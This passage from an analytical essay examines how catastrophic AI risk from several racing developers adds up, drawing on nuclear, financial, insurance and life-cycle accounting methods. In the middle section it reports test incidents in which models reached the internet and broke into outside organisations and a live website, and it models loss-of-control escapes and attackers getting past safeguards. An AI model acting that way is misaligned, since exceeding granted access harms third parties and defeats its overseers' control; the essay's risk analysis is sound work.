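|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 1.5% | 2.98% | 3% | 2% |
| 3 | 2% | 5.88% | 6% | 3% |

With three developers, the total is nearly double the stand-alone sum but still below the sum of the actual risks. The third developer's own risk is 2 percent, but it raises the total by 2.9 percentage points because it also makes the other two more dangerous.

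The total can exceed the sum of the stand-alone risks even if risk is not superadditive for every grouping. Suppose that A and B race each other, which raises each one's risk from 1 to 2 percent, while C, with a stand-alone risk of 1 percent, could cause a catastrophe only through a flaw that would also make A cause one. The total is 3.96 percent, more than the 3 percent sum of the stand-alone risks. But A and B would produce the same 3.96 percent without C, so including C adds less than its stand-alone risk.

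### How large a response is needed

For two developers, subtracting the stand-alone risks from the total gives

excess = rise in A's risk + rise in B's risk − chance that both cause a catastrophe

So the total exceeds the stand-alone sum only when the combined rise is larger than the overlap. If two independent developers both go from a stand-alone risk of p to an actual risk of q, the overlap is q², and the excess is positive when

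q > 1 − √(1 − 2p)

If two developers each have a stand-alone risk of 1 percent, total risk exceeds the sum of the separate assessments once each developer's risk rises to just over 1.005 percent. The required increase is small because two independent catastrophes would coincide only about once in 10,000 cases. At a stand-alone risk of 30 percent, each developer's risk has to reach about 36.8 percent. At 50 percent, no increase is large enough, because the separate risks already add up to 100 percent and total risk can't exceed that.

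If the developers' catastrophes tend to coincide, the response has to be larger:

| Stand-alone risk of each | Needed if independent | Needed if half of each developer's catastrophes coincide with the other's | Needed if all coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.005% | 1.33% | 2% |
| 10% | 10.6% | 13.3% | 20% |
| 30% | 36.8% | 40% | 60% |

When the developers' risks coincide completely, the total equals the risk from one developer. For the total to exceed the sum of the separate assessments, that risk must more than double with two developers and more than triple with three.

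In the example where B drops two weeks of testing, B's risk rises from 1 to 2 percent and A's stays at 1 percent. If the two risks are independent, the total is 2.98 percent, well above the stand-alone sum of 2 percent. But the excess can also be trivial. If both risks had risen only to 1.01 percent, the total would be 2.01 percent, and the race would hardly matter. A regulator therefore learns little from knowing that risk is superadditive without also knowing the size of the excess.

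### Cumulative hazard

Comparing the total risk with the sum of the stand-alone risks can also miss a race response. Suppose that two independent developers each have a stand-alone risk of 30 percent, and racing raises each risk to 35 percent. The total risk rises from 51 percent to 57.8 percent, but it is still below the stand-alone sum of 60 percent.

Cumulative hazard removes this problem. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of getting through the period without a catastrophe:

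H(S) = −ln(1 − v(S))

When developers are independent, we multiply their chances of avoiding a catastrophe, so their cumulative hazards add up exactly. A 30 percent risk is a cumulative hazard of 0.357, so two developers with that risk have a total of 0.713. If racing raises each developer's risk to 35 percent, the total becomes 0.862, and the race accounts for all of the 0.148 increase.

If the total probability exceeds the sum of the stand-alone probabilities, the total cumulative hazard also exceeds the sum of the stand-alone hazards. The reverse is not always true, as this example shows. The two measures are almost the same for small risks. For example, a 1 percent risk is a cumulative hazard of 0.01005.

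Gan adds cumulative hazards across developers. Adding probabilities would not work in the main example, where the 75 percent chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39, or 0.46 for each of the three developers. Each developer's hazard corresponds to a probability of 37 percent, and the three probabilities would sum to 111 percent.

We can use the same model to estimate how much a race might raise the total risk above the sum of the stand-alone risks. If each developer's models are equally dangerous with or without rivals, Gan's formulas imply that a developer with no rivals would take 55 months to get through the takeoff period and have a 4.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Three such risks sum to about 12 percent, compared with 75 percent when all three race. The race multiplies the cumulative hazard by 11. The size of this effect depends on Gan's assumption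 that a developer without rivals has little reason to hurry. A real company might still hurry to satisfy its investors, which would raise its stand-alone risk and make the excess smaller.

Cumulative hazard removes only the overlap that would happen by chance. Suppose two developers each have a risk of 1 percent and their catastrophes always coincide. Their total cumulative hazard is 0.010, half the stand-alone sum of 0.020. If racing then doubles both risks, the total rises to 0.020, almost the same as the stand-alone sum. A regulator who saw no difference might conclude that the developers did not affect each other, when the large increase from racing had offset the complete overlap.

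For disasters that can happen repeatedly, such as major cyberattacks, a regulator may care more about how many to expect. The expected number is always the sum of the actual probabilities, whether or not the disasters coincide. If racing doubles each of three developers' risk from 1 to 2 percent, the expected number rises from 0.03 to 0.06, even if all three would fail together.

### One attacker with several models to choose from

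If an attacker needs help from only one model, a second model may add little risk. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance this year that a group capable of a biological attack seeks help from AI, and either A's or B's model would be enough. Then v(A), v(B) and v(A, B) are all 1 percent, so the total risk, v(A, B), is half the sum of v(A) and v(B).

A group blocked by one model's safeguards can try another model. Suppose the group has a 20 percent chance of getting past each company's safeguards, independently. Each model alone then carries a risk of 0.2 percent, and the two together carry 0.36 percent. If racing weakens the safeguards so that the group's chance rises to 30 percent for each model, the total risk is 0.51 percent, which is more than the 0.4 percent found by adding the two original stand-alone risks.

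But if the safeguards were weak to begin with, racing can't push the total risk above the sum of the stand-alone risks. The chance that such a group exists is 1 percent, so the total could not exceed 1 percent even if both companies removed their safeguards completely. With a 60 percent chance of getting past each company's safeguards, the stand-alone risks already sum to 1.2 percent.

This limit assumes that careless releases do not create more attackers. Williams and colleagues point out that weaker safeguards on a well-known model could make more people aware that AI can help them. If this doubled the number of groups looking for help, the total risk could exceed the sum of the separate assessments. Williams and colleagues also think switching between models is probably easy in most cases, which increases the overlap for attackers who already know what is available.

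### Flaws that several developers share

Williams and colleagues write that if one risky model carries a 1 percent chance of a loss-of-control event, two such models "could double that probability". If the models fail independently, the total is 1.99 percent, which is nearly double. If both would fail for the same reason at the same time, the second model adds no risk.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence from ordinary errors that models from different companies choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. This suggests that the models are not independent, so anyone who judges their variety by counting companies will overestimate it.

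In *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), Nogueira and colleagues report similar findings for software. They had twelve models write programs for 224 problems, and programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. A majority vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have with independent errors. Other research cited in the paper found that errors become more correlated as models become more capable. If this also applies to dangerous failures, the overlap in failures between frontier developers' models could grow.

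*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. These correlations probably overstate how much the models have in common, because the study measures error as the difference between a forecast and what happened, and all three models face the same outcomes. Two forecasters who gave every coin toss a 50 percent chance of heads would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any flaw.

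None of these studies measures catastrophes, and two models that make the same coding mistake might still fail differently when someone attacks them. The studies are better evidence against assuming by default that models fail independently than they are of how much their failures overlap.

Developers can also share a weakness outside their models. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (August 2026) reported that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had all reached the internet and compromised outside organisations during cybersecurity tests with one contractor, Irregular. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* acknowledges that some of its test environments unintentionally gave models internet access. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), OpenAI's models broke into a live website that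 happened to have the same name as the simulation's fictional company. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents involving Irregular. Anthropic later found a fourth and attributes all four to a misconfiguration in tests built by the same partner.

Suppose a contractor had a 10 percent chance each year of making a mistake that let every client's model out. Each of three clients would face a 10 percent risk, but the chance of at least one escape would also be 10 percent, not 30. The mistake could still lead to three separate break-ins, as there were several in 2026, so the overlap lowers the chance of at least one incident but not the expected number of incidents.

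The effect of a shared flaw also depends on which risk the race increases. Suppose that A and B each have a stand-alone risk of 1 percent, with 0.6 points from a shared flaw that would cause both to fail and 0.4 points from separate flaws. The total risk is about 1.4 percent. If hurried testing leaves more separate flaws in each model, the total exceeds 2 percent, the sum of the separate assessments, once each developer's risk reaches about 1.3 percent. If it only makes both developers more likely to miss the shared flaw, the total doesn't exceed 2 percent until each developer's risk reaches about 1.6 percent.

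### Leaders and rivals that slow down

The total can also be less than the sum if only the most capable model is dangerous, as Fudenberg and Koh assume. Suppose A and B would each create a risk of 1 percent if alone at the frontier. When both are active and B leads, A's model adds no danger of its own, so the total is 1 percent if B behaves as it would alone. But if competition from A leads B to develop a model with a risk of 2.5 percent, the total exceeds 2 percent, the sum of their separate risks.

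Race responses can also lower risk. If A's release goes badly and B responds by testing for longer, B's risk might fall from 1 to 0.7 percent. If A's risk stays at 1 percent and the two risks are independent, the total is 1.69 percent. The effect would be similar if a laggard gave up the race or a developer adopted a rival's safety technique. In these cases, separate assessments made before the response overstate the total.

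### Dangers that need more than one model

The total risk can exceed the sum of the stand-alone risks even when no developer changes its conduct. Suppose an attack on a power company requires finding a weakness in its software and then exploiting it, and model A can do only the first step and model B only the second. Then v(A) and v(B) are both zero, but v(A, B) might be 0.5 percent.

This does not break Boole's inequality either. If we count the attack once for A's model and once for B's, the actual probabilities sum to 1 percent, which is more than the total. But if each company counts only what its own model could do alone, neither assessment includes the attack, and the sum is zero.

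AI agents can create similar dangers without any attacker. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, describe behaviour in a whole system that we can't deduce from its separate parts. In one scenario, trading agents in a smart electricity grid might follow one another and make the market unstable, or learn to keep prices high without an explicit agreement. The study uses scenarios to identify possible risks and does not estimate how likely they are.

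To separate these technical interactions from a race response, we need a middle case in which both models are available but each developer behaves as it would have done alone. Here is an example, assuming that the sources of risk are independent:

| Case | A's own risk | B's own risk | Risk of an attack that needs both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone risks added together | 1% | 1% | none | 2% |
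| Both models available, conduct unchanged | 1% | 1% | 0.5% | 2.48% |
| Both models available, both developers hurry | 1.5% | 1.5% | 0.8% | 3.75% |

The total risk is 1.75 percentage points higher than the sum of the separate assessments. Having both models available adds 0.48 points, after allowing for a small overlap, and the developers' change in conduct adds the other 1.27. The 1.27 points include the rise in combined attacks from 0.5 to 0.8 percent, which happens only because there are two models and their developers hurried.

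A regulator could bring the total risk down to 2.48 percent by making both companies keep to their original testing schedules. Reducing it further would require tests that use the two models together, which neither company can easily run alone.

### Facts that decide the question

For any particular set of developers, the total exceeds the sum of their stand-alone risks if the rise in their own risks, plus any danger that requires several of their models, is greater than the overlap between their catastrophes. To find out, a regulator would need to know:

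- how likely each developer was to cause a catastrophe under the plan it would have followed without rivals, and how likely it is under the plan it actually follows
- how often one attacker, flaw or contractor would be behind several developers' catastrophes
- which attacks or accidents would require more than one developer's model
- whether less capable models are dangerous in their own right

The estimates would also have to cover the same period and the same kind of harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that no company stated the risk it would tolerate as a combination of probability and severity. xAI's framework refers to more than a hundred deaths or a billion dollars in damage from misuse, while OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths. Even if both companies published probabilities, adding them would combine the chances of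 differently defined harms. Ziosi and colleagues note that established methods for combining risks range from weighted sums to methods that account for how risks affect one another, but that few researchers have examined whether they work for frontier AI.

Rough answers may still be enough when stand-alone risks are low. If the main danger is that each developer's model might escape control through its own flaws, the risks overlap little, and almost any net rise in them would push the total above the sum of the separate assessments. The overlap is large if the main danger is that a few attackers will use whichever model is available. In that case, the total may stay below the sum even after every developer has weakened its safeguards.

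## Risk accounts that hold each developer's conduct fixed

A regulator estimating the total risk from several developers could borrow methods from nuclear engineering, finance and insurance, which have long dealt with losses that occur together. Most of these methods treat each party's conduct as fixed. They can often show that one developer has become more dangerous, but not that another developer's release is the reason.

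### Adding up developers' own estimates

The simplest account adds up one probability from each developer. If A and B each report 1 percent, the sum is 2 percent. If B then drops two weeks of testing, the true total rises to almost 3 percent, but the sum stays at 2 percent until B reports again.

Developers rarely publish risk figures that can be added together. Ziosi and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice accepts several formats, including a score such as "moderate", a grid entry such as "unlikely, high impact", and a range of probabilities. A score of "moderate" cannot be added to a probability of 2 to 4 percent.

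More frequent reports would shorten the delay. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes a risk budget for a single AI system, with a maximum allowable risk for its datasets, hardware and models. The organisation continually updates its estimate of how much of the budget each component is using. A regulator could adapt this by giving each developer a budget of, say, 1.5 percent. If B's risk rose from 1 to 2 percent, the regulator would soon know that B had exceeded its budget, provided the estimate reflected the quality of B's testing and not just its model's capability.

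But B's entry would look the same if B had trained a more capable model, or if hackers had found a new way around its safeguards. A's entry would not change. The regulator could order B to restore its tests, but would have no warning that A's next release might have the same effect.

Statements of marginal risk are harder to add, because each developer may use a different baseline. Suppose that three developers make these changes over four months:

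| Month | Event | Marginal risk reported | Total risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Starting point | none | 1.0% |
| February | A releases a new model | 0.3 points | 1.3% |
| March | C relaxes safeguards on an old model | none | 1.5% |
| April | B releases a new model | 0.1 points | 1.6% |

The reported figures sum to 0.4 points, but the risk has risen by 0.6. The sum omits C's change because C released nothing and so had nothing to report. That change may well have been a response to A. Readers also can't work out the total risk from the two statements, because neither gives the level of risk it started from.

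Chaining the statements together could repair this. Each developer would have to report the date and absolute risk of its baseline as well as the amount it added. A's statement would then end at 1.3 percent and B's would begin at 1.5 percent, revealing a gap of 0.2 percentage points. The regulator would know that something had raised the risk in between, but not what. Chaining also requires estimates of absolute risk, and developers use marginal risk partly to avoid making those estimates.

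### Shared causes and neighbouring reactors

Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to break an accident into steps, estimate the probability of each, and calculate how often the whole sequence should occur. They pay particular attention to common-cause failures, in which one cause disables several components. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, explains that such failures can defeat redundancy. For example, a backup pump is little use if a flood stops both pumps.

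The simplest method is the beta-factor model. Write Q for the probability that one component fails, and β for the share of that probability due to causes that would disable every component in the group. For two similar components,

chance that both fail ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

The first term covers failures from a shared cause, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a page from a software manual, leaves out the second term because it is usually tiny.

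Suppose that A's and B's models each have a 1 percent chance of escaping their developer's control, and that β is 0.2. Each model then has a 0.2 percent chance of escaping through a shared flaw and a 0.8 percent chance of escaping through a flaw of its own. The chance that both escape is about 0.21 percent, some 20 times what it would be if the escapes were independent. The chance that at least one escapes falls from 1.99 to 1.79 percent.

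This formula is a clear improvement on plain addition when developers share a contractor or a training method. But its only inputs are Q and β. If B hurries, an analyst has to notice and enter a higher Q for B, and the formula has no place to record why Q rose.

A site with several nuclear reactors raises much the same question as an industry with several developers, and nuclear regulators have gone further in addressing it. According to the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, analysts have often estimated the risk at such sites by adding up the reactors' separate risks or combining them in some other simplistic way. The 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan made the weakness of this approach obvious. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Status of Site-Level (Including Multi-Unit) Probabilistic Safety Assessment Developments* explains that simultaneous accidents can strain shared equipment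 and emergency response resources. The IAEA's *Multi-unit Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (2023) sets out a method for including such accidents in risk estimates.

*NRC-RES' Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project* (Cooper and Kuritzky, 2026) reports a full assessment by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission of a site with two nearly identical reactors. The analysts first looked for events that could affect both reactors, such as earthquakes, high winds, and power grid failures. They then looked for other links, including shared equipment, identical components, staff with the same training, and fires that could spread from one reactor to the other.

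Each link was given a coupling factor, roughly the chance that a failure at one reactor also occurs at the other. The factor was 0.2 for most common-cause failures and 1 for those involving very large groups of components. These were deliberately cautious guesses. Even the nuclear industry, after decades of operation, has recorded too few such failures to estimate the factors well.

The analysts estimated that one reactor would suffer core damage (overheating that damages its fuel) about once in 8,000 years of operation, and that both would suffer it together about a tenth as often, or once in about 77,000 years. Adding the two reactors' separate figures would therefore overstate the chance of damage to at least one by only about 5 percent. However, the ratio of joint to single damage varies widely with the cause. When the grid fails, joint damage is at most about 5 percent as frequent as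 damage to a single reactor, but in the most violent earthquakes, damage to one reactor always means damage to both.

The closest thing in the assessment to a race response is its category of human and organisational links. The two reactors share procedures, training and a technical support centre, which could help or harm both at once. But these links concern how staff cope with an accident. The reactors are not competing, so one starting up first gives nobody at the other a reason to skip inspections.

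An analyst could add a competitor's decision as a separate branch, so that the sequence begins with A's release and then splits according to whether B cuts its testing. If B has a 60 percent chance of doing so, and its risk is 2 percent with the cut and 1 percent without it, then B's risk after A's release is 1.6 percent. To estimate the 60 percent, the analyst would need evidence or a theory about how B's managers decide, which records of equipment failures don't contain.

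### Banks that fail together

Financial regulators faced a similar problem after the crisis of 2007–09, in which losses spread among banks that had each assessed their own risk. The usual measure of one bank's risk is value at risk, or VaR. A bank's 99 percent VaR is the loss it should exceed only 1 percent of the time.

Adrian and Brunnermeier, in *CoVaR*, extend this to the whole financial system. CoVaR is the system's VaR given that a particular institution is in a particular state. Their main measure, ΔCoVaR, compares two such states:

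ΔCoVaR = system's VaR when the institution is at its own VaR − system's VaR when the institution is at its median

Suppose the system's 99 percent VaR is a loss of 6 percent in a week when a bank has its median result, and 10 percent in a week when the bank's loss equals its own 99 percent VaR. The bank's ΔCoVaR is then 4 percentage points.

Adrian and Brunnermeier estimated ΔCoVaR from weekly share returns for 1,823 American financial institutions between 1971 and 2013. An institution's ΔCoVaR could differ greatly from its VaR, so a regulator who looked only at each institution's own risk would overlook some of those most closely tied to a crisis. They also built a forward-looking version from features such as size and reliance on borrowing. Its value at the end of 2006 would have predicted more than a third of institutions' ΔCoVaR during the financial crisis.

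CoVaR looks promising for AI because it starts from the interdependence that separate assessments leave out. But it measures how losses move together, and Adrian and Brunnermeier are explicit that this does not establish what causes them. Two banks may lose money in the same week because one's failure hurt the other, or because both had lent to the same property developers. In their example, a large bank is split into many identical small ones. Each small bank has the same ΔCoVaR as the original because they all tend to fail at the same time, even though any one failure might harm nobody else.

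If A's and B's models became riskier in the same months, CoVaR would not show whether one developer was racing to keep up with the other or both were short of experienced testers. It can also understate a troubled bank's effect on other institutions, because they may rearrange their business to protect themselves.

Another mismatch is that ΔCoVaR describes the system when one institution is in distress, but a race response begins with a rival's success, such as A's release of an excellent model. To capture that response, an analyst would have to redefine the measure to compare the industry's risk after a gain by A with its risk in an ordinary week.

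Even then, the data would be missing. Adrian and Brunnermeier required at least 260 weeks of share returns for each institution, and the worst 1 percent of 260 weeks is two or three weeks. There are no such weeks for AI catastrophes, and Ziosi and colleagues name loss of control as a risk with no relevant historical data. Share prices would be a poor substitute, since they reflect what investors expect to gain or lose and leave out most of the harm to everyone else.

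*Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that missing data is only part of the difficulty, because analysts have not thought of many possible disasters and so cannot assign them probabilities. It proposes that one group write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes and that insurance underwriters, working independently, estimate the probability and cost of each. This could produce estimates even where no losses have occurred, but they would include a race response only if one of the accounts did.

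### Buffers that tighten when capabilities surge

After the financial crisis, regulators required banks to hold more capital when lending grew unusually fast. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes something similar for AI. In place of capital, developers would have to provide "buffers" of safety work and restrictions, such as independent audits or limits on how quickly they expand a model's use. The scheme would start as voluntary and initially cover models that developers use internally.

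The main measure of a model's potential for damage is its effective compute-at-risk:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the computing power used in training. A is the model's autonomy and R its reach into other systems, each on a scale from 0 to 1. In Mehta's example, a developer uses a model internally as a research agent. If C is 3 × 10²⁶ operations, A is 0.70 and R is 0.15, their product, ECAR, is about 3.2 × 10²⁵. But the developer has disclosed only part of what the model can access, so the regulator uses the top of the plausible range for A and R (0.85 and 0.25), which raises ECAR to about 6.4 × 10²⁵. That is above the illustrative threshold of 5 × 10²⁵ for the strictest tier, so the developer gets a higher risk rating than it would have with full disclosure.

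Two other measures cover testing. One scores how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. The other counts the hours that experts have spent attacking it, and gives less weight to hours from testers with little independence or limited access. In the example, 1,680 hours count as 588, below the illustrative minimum of 1,000.

Unlike the earlier accounts, this one has an input that would directly reflect B's decision to cut its tests. Suppose B had planned 1,200 weighted hours of testing over six weeks but stopped after four weeks, at 800 hours. It would fall below the minimum and face stricter controls. If it had planned 1,800 hours and stopped at 1,200, it would still pass, even though it had also cut a third of its testing. In both cases the regulator would see the hours but not the reason for the cut.

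A's release could make B's model look safer. Mehta scales autonomy relative to the most autonomous model in the industry, and reach relative to the most widely used one. If A produced a model twice as autonomous as any before it, the autonomy score of the model in Mehta's example would halve, and so would its ECAR. Even the cautious estimate would fall to 3.2 × 10²⁵, and the unchanged model would leave the strictest tier. Mehta regards this rescaling as an advantage because the measure keeps up with the frontier. But for a regulator worried about races, the rescaling has the same defect as marginal risk with a moving baseline, unless the limits for each tier move too.

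Mehta proposes a Capability Surge Index to respond to the industry as a whole. It tracks how fast the leading developers' combined ECAR is rising, along with scores on standard tests of AI agents and any crossing of a declared danger threshold. Every leading developer's buffers tighten when the index rises quickly and relax in calmer periods. The rescaling could distort this index as well. If A doubled the autonomy of the frontier without using more computing power, everyone else's ECAR would halve and the combined figure would fall during a surge, so any warning would have to come from the other two inputs.

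Mehta acknowledges that a regulator cannot tell from the index alone whether a surge comes from racing, a genuine acceleration or the spread of ideas. The index is meant to make the regulator explain publicly why it has or has not tightened the rules, which may be enough to slow a race. If a surge triggers two extra weeks of independent testing for every leading developer, B gains much less by cutting two weeks of its own testing, whatever its reason for doing so.

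But a regulator that does not measure the response can't tell whether the buffers are working. If the index levels off after the rules tighten, the cause could be the rules or a shortage of chips. The buffers could also backfire. Mehta warns that developers may rush to pass a milestone before stricter rules take effect, or hide their progress. If B expects two extra weeks of testing to become compulsory in July, it has a good reason to release in June. Mehta would reduce this incentive by tightening the rules gradually and basing them on past averages. But the proposal lets controls tighten at once when a model crosses a danger threshold, which gives a developer a reason to postpone the test that would reveal the crossing.

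### What insurers track

Insurers worry about accumulation risk, the danger that one event will produce claims from many customers at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three companies supply the models for more than 80 percent of deployments. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses for up to $10 million each, and 400 of them rely on B's model. One serious flaw in that model could cost the insurer up to $4 billion.

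Trout and colleagues also list risks that do not come from a single supplier, such as an attack that works on every company's models, a court ruling that makes many businesses liable at once, and harmful interactions between AI agents. A release can also change an insurer's exposure without containing a flaw. They cite Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. Such a model can raise the risk of a cyberattack even for businesses that have never used it.

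To estimate these losses, an insurer needs to know which models its customers use and what could fail at the same time. Trout and colleagues find that nobody systematically tracks much of this information or has yet built formal models of AI catastrophes. For now, insurers mostly protect themselves by excluding some losses, such as those from large failures at a model's supplier, and by limiting cover to tens of millions of dollars.

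A map of which customers depend on B shows the size of a possible loss, but not how B's haste changes its probability. Haste could also weaken one of the main protections, the backup that most companies building applications keep from another supplier so that a failure at B need not stop their service. If A and B have both cut their tests because of each other, the backup is less reliable just when customers are more likely to need it. An insurer that estimated the two failure rates in a year when neither developer was rushing would charge too little.

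### When conduct changes, so do the measurements

That insurer's mistake is an instance of a general problem. The best-known statement of it is *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (Lucas, 1976), which criticised the statistical models that economists used to compare government policies. Economists estimated these models from past data and then assumed that the same relationships would hold under a new policy. But the relationships came from people's decisions, which change when their expectations change.

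One of Lucas's examples is household spending. Suppose households spend 90 percent of any income they regard as permanent and save all of a temporary windfall. If half of the past variation in income was temporary, an economist will find that households spent about 45 cents of each extra dollar. That figure is correct for the past, but if the government then raises incomes permanently, households will spend 90 cents of each extra dollar, and a forecast based on the old figure will be half the true amount.

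The same can happen to the beta factor. Suppose analysts correctly estimate β at 0.2 while A and B each have a 1 percent risk. Racing then doubles both risks, only because hurried testers miss more of the flaws unique to each model. The shared risk is still 0.2 percent, so the true β has fallen to 0.1. An analyst who enters the new 2 percent risks but keeps the old β will estimate the chance that both fail at 0.43 percent, when it is really 0.23 percent.

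Rules meant to reduce risk can themselves change developers' conduct. In Gan's model, for example, developers offset part of the benefit of compulsory safety research by racing faster. Adrian and Brunnermeier advise financial regulators not to use ΔCoVaR as a target or as a basis for taxes, because an institution's ΔCoVaR depends on the risks that other institutions take and changes when regulation changes their behaviour.

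The critique applies to some inputs more than others. A new regulation does not make an earthquake more likely, so much of the reactor assessment would still hold after a policy change. Economists also disagree about how often their forecasts fail because expectations changed.

Lucas accepted that the models he criticised could forecast well over short periods. Forecasters kept adjusting them to fit recent data, and this worked because people usually change their habits slowly. But he argued that this success did not show that the models could predict the effects of a new policy. Likewise, a continually updated account of AI risk could estimate next month's total risk well if developers kept behaving as before. It could still be badly wrong about what B would do if A held back its release.

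## Risk accounts that include rivals' responses

To predict what B would do if A held back its model, an account of risk has to take the comparison that defines A's effect on B and extend it to every developer. With R again standing for the probability of catastrophe from one developer's models, and ignoring the small chance that two developers both cause a catastrophe,

effect of A's release = sum over all developers of [R(A releases) − R(A holds back)]

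In the earlier example, A's release raises A's own risk from 0 to 1 percent and B's from 1 to 2 percent, so it adds 2 percentage points, twice what A would report. If A would use the model internally even without releasing it, at a risk of 0.3 percent, the release adds only 1.7 points. If a third developer responded by testing for longer, we would subtract the fall in its risk.

### The records it needs

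An analyst needs B's planned test schedule as well as the one it followed. The plan must date from before A's release, and ideally from before any rumour of it, because B could later write a plan for four weeks of testing and claim that it had always intended this. The analyst also needs a list of the requirements that B waived, because B could keep its six weeks but drop half of the experiments, or release the model before engineers finish a required safeguard. Either change would raise the risk without altering the schedule.

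Minutes and messages that record why a date changed can help to show whether a rival was responding to A or to something else, such as a late delivery of chips. Employees' accounts of OpenAI's motive helped in a similar way for GPT-4o. But a manager may have several reasons for a change and write down only the most respectable one.

The analyst also needs to know how capable each company's internal models were. This shows how large the gap between A and B was, which matters in most models of AI races, and how dangerous a flaw in B's model could have been. The records should also include what B's managers believed about A at the time, since B may have reacted to a rumour.

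Even complete records describe only what happened. B's original plan is a reasonable guess at what B would have done if A had held back, but B might have cut a week of testing anyway.

### Dividing the extra risk between developers

In the example, the total risk after A's release is 3 percent. Here are four ways to divide it, in percentage points:

| Method | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger by origin | 1 | 2 | 3 |
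| Ledger by cause | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Extra point charged to both | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Shapley value | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

A ledger by origin lists each risk under the developer whose model would cause the catastrophe. A ledger by cause lists B's extra point under A, because B would not have cut its testing without A's release. If we list the extra point under both, the entries add up to 4, although the total risk is 3.

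Counting 2 points against each company can still make sense if a regulator wants each to face the full effect of its choices, because either could have lowered the total by 2 points by not releasing its model. But the regulator could not publish the sum of the points counted against each company as the total risk.

The Shapley value, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, divides a total by imagining that the developers join one at a time. We note how much the total rises when a particular developer joins, repeat this for every possible order, and take the average. Gan's average over two orders works in the same way. With v for total risk, as before,

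A's Shapley value = ½ × v(A) + ½ × [v(A, B) − v(B)] = ½ × 1 + ½ × (3 − 1) = 1.5

B's value is the same, but the values can differ when there are more rivals. If A's release pushes both B and C from 1 to 2 percent, and B and C do not affect each other, the total is 5 points. A's Shapley value is then 2 points, and B's and C's are 1.5 each, because each extra point is split equally between A and the rival whose risk rose.

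The fairness of an equal split between A and B is debatable. The calculation uses only the totals, so it would give the same answer if A had cut its testing because of B. It leaves out that A moved first and that B chose to cut its tests. A had no control over B's schedule, while B knew which tests it was dropping and could have kept them. If A's release excused B, any developer could excuse weak testing by pointing to a rival. On the other hand, A may have chosen its release date to put pressure on B. No risk model can calculate how to divide the blame, because that is a moral or legal judgment. If a regulator decides that B deserves four fifths of the blame for the extra point, the entries become 1.2 for A and 1.8 for B.

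All four accounts except the ledger by origin require an estimate of v(B), the risk from B if A had held back.

### Two kinds of account in life-cycle assessment

Environmental researchers have worked on a similar problem for decades. Life-cycle assessment estimates a product's environmental effects, from raw materials to disposal. The National Academies' *Fundamentals of Life-Cycle Assessment* (2022) distinguishes attributional assessments, which assign part of the world's existing emissions to a product, from consequential assessments, which estimate how a decision would change emissions.

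In theory, attributional assessments of all final products would add up to the world's total emissions, so they need a check for double counting, as *Attributional & consequential life cycle assessment* points out. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Market information in life cycle assessment* distinguishes between asking whom to blame for the way things are (attributional) and asking what would have happened if we had acted differently (consequential).

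Consequential estimates for separate actions don't have to sum to the estimate for taking them together. In the AI example, persuading A to hold back would lower the risk by 2 points, and making B keep its tests despite A's release would lower it by 1. Doing both would still lower it by only 2, because B has no reason to cut its tests if A holds back.

*The most important GHG accounting concept you may not have heard of* (Brander, 2021) shows how an attributional account of greenhouse gases (GHG) can mislead a company. Scottish whisky distillers began burning leftover grain in place of fossil fuels, which lowered the emissions in their own accounts. But livestock farmers had used that grain as feed and now had to buy more soy meal, which contributes to deforestation abroad. The effect on total emissions depends on what would otherwise have happened to the grain. A reader objected that some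 of it might have rotted and released methane, in which case burning it could reduce emissions, and Brander agreed.

Something similar could happen with AI testing. Suppose A hires most of the available expert testers for two months, and its risk falls from 1 to 0.8 percent. B can't find enough testers, so its risk rises from 1 to 1.5 percent. A's own assessment shows an improvement, although the two developers' total risk has risen by 0.3 percentage points.

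Brander recommends using attributional accounts to set budgets and track progress, and consequential ones to check whether a particular action helps. British government guidance once mixed the two by letting companies subtract emissions they had avoided by recycling waste, so their accounts showed neither their actual emissions nor the full effect of their decisions. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it subtracted from its own risk the harm that its good example had supposedly prevented at a rival.

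### What biofuels show about modelling responses

Governments have used consequential estimates for biofuels for more than fifteen years. When refiners turn maize into ethanol, crop prices rise, and farmers, possibly on another continent, clear forest or grassland to grow more. Researchers call this indirect land-use change. American law requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to include significant effects of this kind when it calculates a fuel's emissions.

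The estimates vary widely, as Resources for the Future's *Indirect Land-Use Change* (Joiner, Lohawala and Wibbenmeyer, 2026) shows. In 2008, Searchinger and colleagues predicted that replacing petrol with corn ethanol would nearly double emissions over the first 30 years and take about 167 years to break even. Two years later, Hertel and colleagues used an economic model called GTAP to estimate land-use emissions at 27 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per megajoule of fuel, about 72 percent lower than Searchinger's figure but still enough to outweigh ethanol's benefits. By 2017, changes to GTAP had reduced its estimate to 12 grams.

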